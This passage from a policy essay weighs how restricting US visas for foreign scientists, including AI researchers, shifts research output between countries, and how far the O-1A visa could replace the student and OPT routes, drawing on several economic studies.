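All these estimates count a scientist who works in London as lost. If she would have written ten papers in California but writes only seven in London, the United States loses ten papers, Britain gains seven and the world loses three. The benefit of working with her similarly shifts from American researchers to British ones.

When the United States loses a researcher, the world loses less than America does as long as she keeps doing research elsewhere. Erdal Arikan, for example, developed polar codes after he returned to Turkey. But if a researcher gives up research because no other country offers her a suitable job, the world loses all the papers she would have written.

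Moving to the United States can also help the people a scientist leaves behind. Marta Prato found that European inventors became more productive after a collaborator migrated there, according to the Hoover Institution. The migrant met new people, learned new ideas and passed them on to colleagues at home. If that person stayed in Europe, Europeans would lose this source of ideas, so they might gain less from an American restriction than a simple count of scientists suggests. Migrants who return also bring American experience home. About a third of skilled migrants worldwide go back within five years, according to Kermani and McQuade, so some of those who lose a visa would have left before long anyway.

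Someone who cares mainly about the American lead over China will measure the loss differently. If the scientist writes seven papers in Beijing instead of ten in California, the gap between the two countries narrows by 17 papers, although the world loses only three. By this measure, a move to Beijing is much worse than a move to London. The same reasoning can support restricting visas if training Chinese students in America mostly helps China when they go home.

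Simon rejects this measure because he sees the rivalry as one between research systems. He accepts that limiting access might weaken China, which had as many as 372,000 students at American universities at the 2019 peak, but he argues that policies aimed at denying individuals to China make the American system less open. Borjas and Doran's findings on mathematicians support part of his case, since adding talented people to a field with too few posts produced little extra research.

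### What an O-1A route would save

The O-1A works best for established scientists, whose departure would do the most immediate damage. Besides doing their own research, they train students and make their co-authors more productive. Borjas and Doran cite two studies of German universities that lost leading scientists under the Nazis. The studies found that the scientists' doctoral students suffered, but their remaining colleagues did not become less productive. If the same is true in AI, keeping a professor on an O-1A protects the next generation of researchers as well as her own output.

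There is also a case for waiting until researchers have proved themselves. Bernstein and colleagues found that inventors produce little at the start of their careers and peak in their late thirties and early forties, and that immigrants pull ahead of Americans around that peak. A researcher who qualifies for an O-1A at 32 has her most productive years ahead of her. The United States could in theory recruit her after Germany or Canada has paid for her training.

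Established researchers are harder to persuade to move. Most of the Chinese NeurIPS authors who were in the United States in 2019 were still there six years later, and the same attachments to colleagues, homes and schools would keep a successful scientist in Munich or Toronto. Some would come for a much better job, but the United States would be competing for people who already had good ones. It now attracts many researchers at 22, when they have fewer reasons to stay home.

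For new PhDs, the O-1A would recover only part of the loss from ending OPT. If half would still find sponsors, as Clemens and colleagues assume, the number of foreign PhDs getting work visas would fall 36 percent, from 43 in every 100 to about 28. The drop would be 27 percent if a quarter of the missing 15 qualified for an O-1A, and 18 percent if half did. The O-1A would probably recover less than this, because graduates with strong records are the most likely to have found a sponsor anyway.

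The O-1A cannot make up for the loss of students who never enroll. O'Brien reports that in a review of recent American winners of the Nobel science prizes, the Turing Award and other major honors, 47 percent were foreign-born, and two-thirds of those first came as students. These former students made up almost a third of all the winners. Few of them could have shown extraordinary ability when they arrived. Some might have come later on the strength of work done elsewhere, so that share is an upper limit on how many winners the US would have lost by closing the student route.

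The O-1A would also do little for researchers whose contributions are hard to document, unless their employer pays them enough for salary to count as evidence. A system that relied on it would therefore leave a larger share of the remaining foreign researchers at the largest companies.
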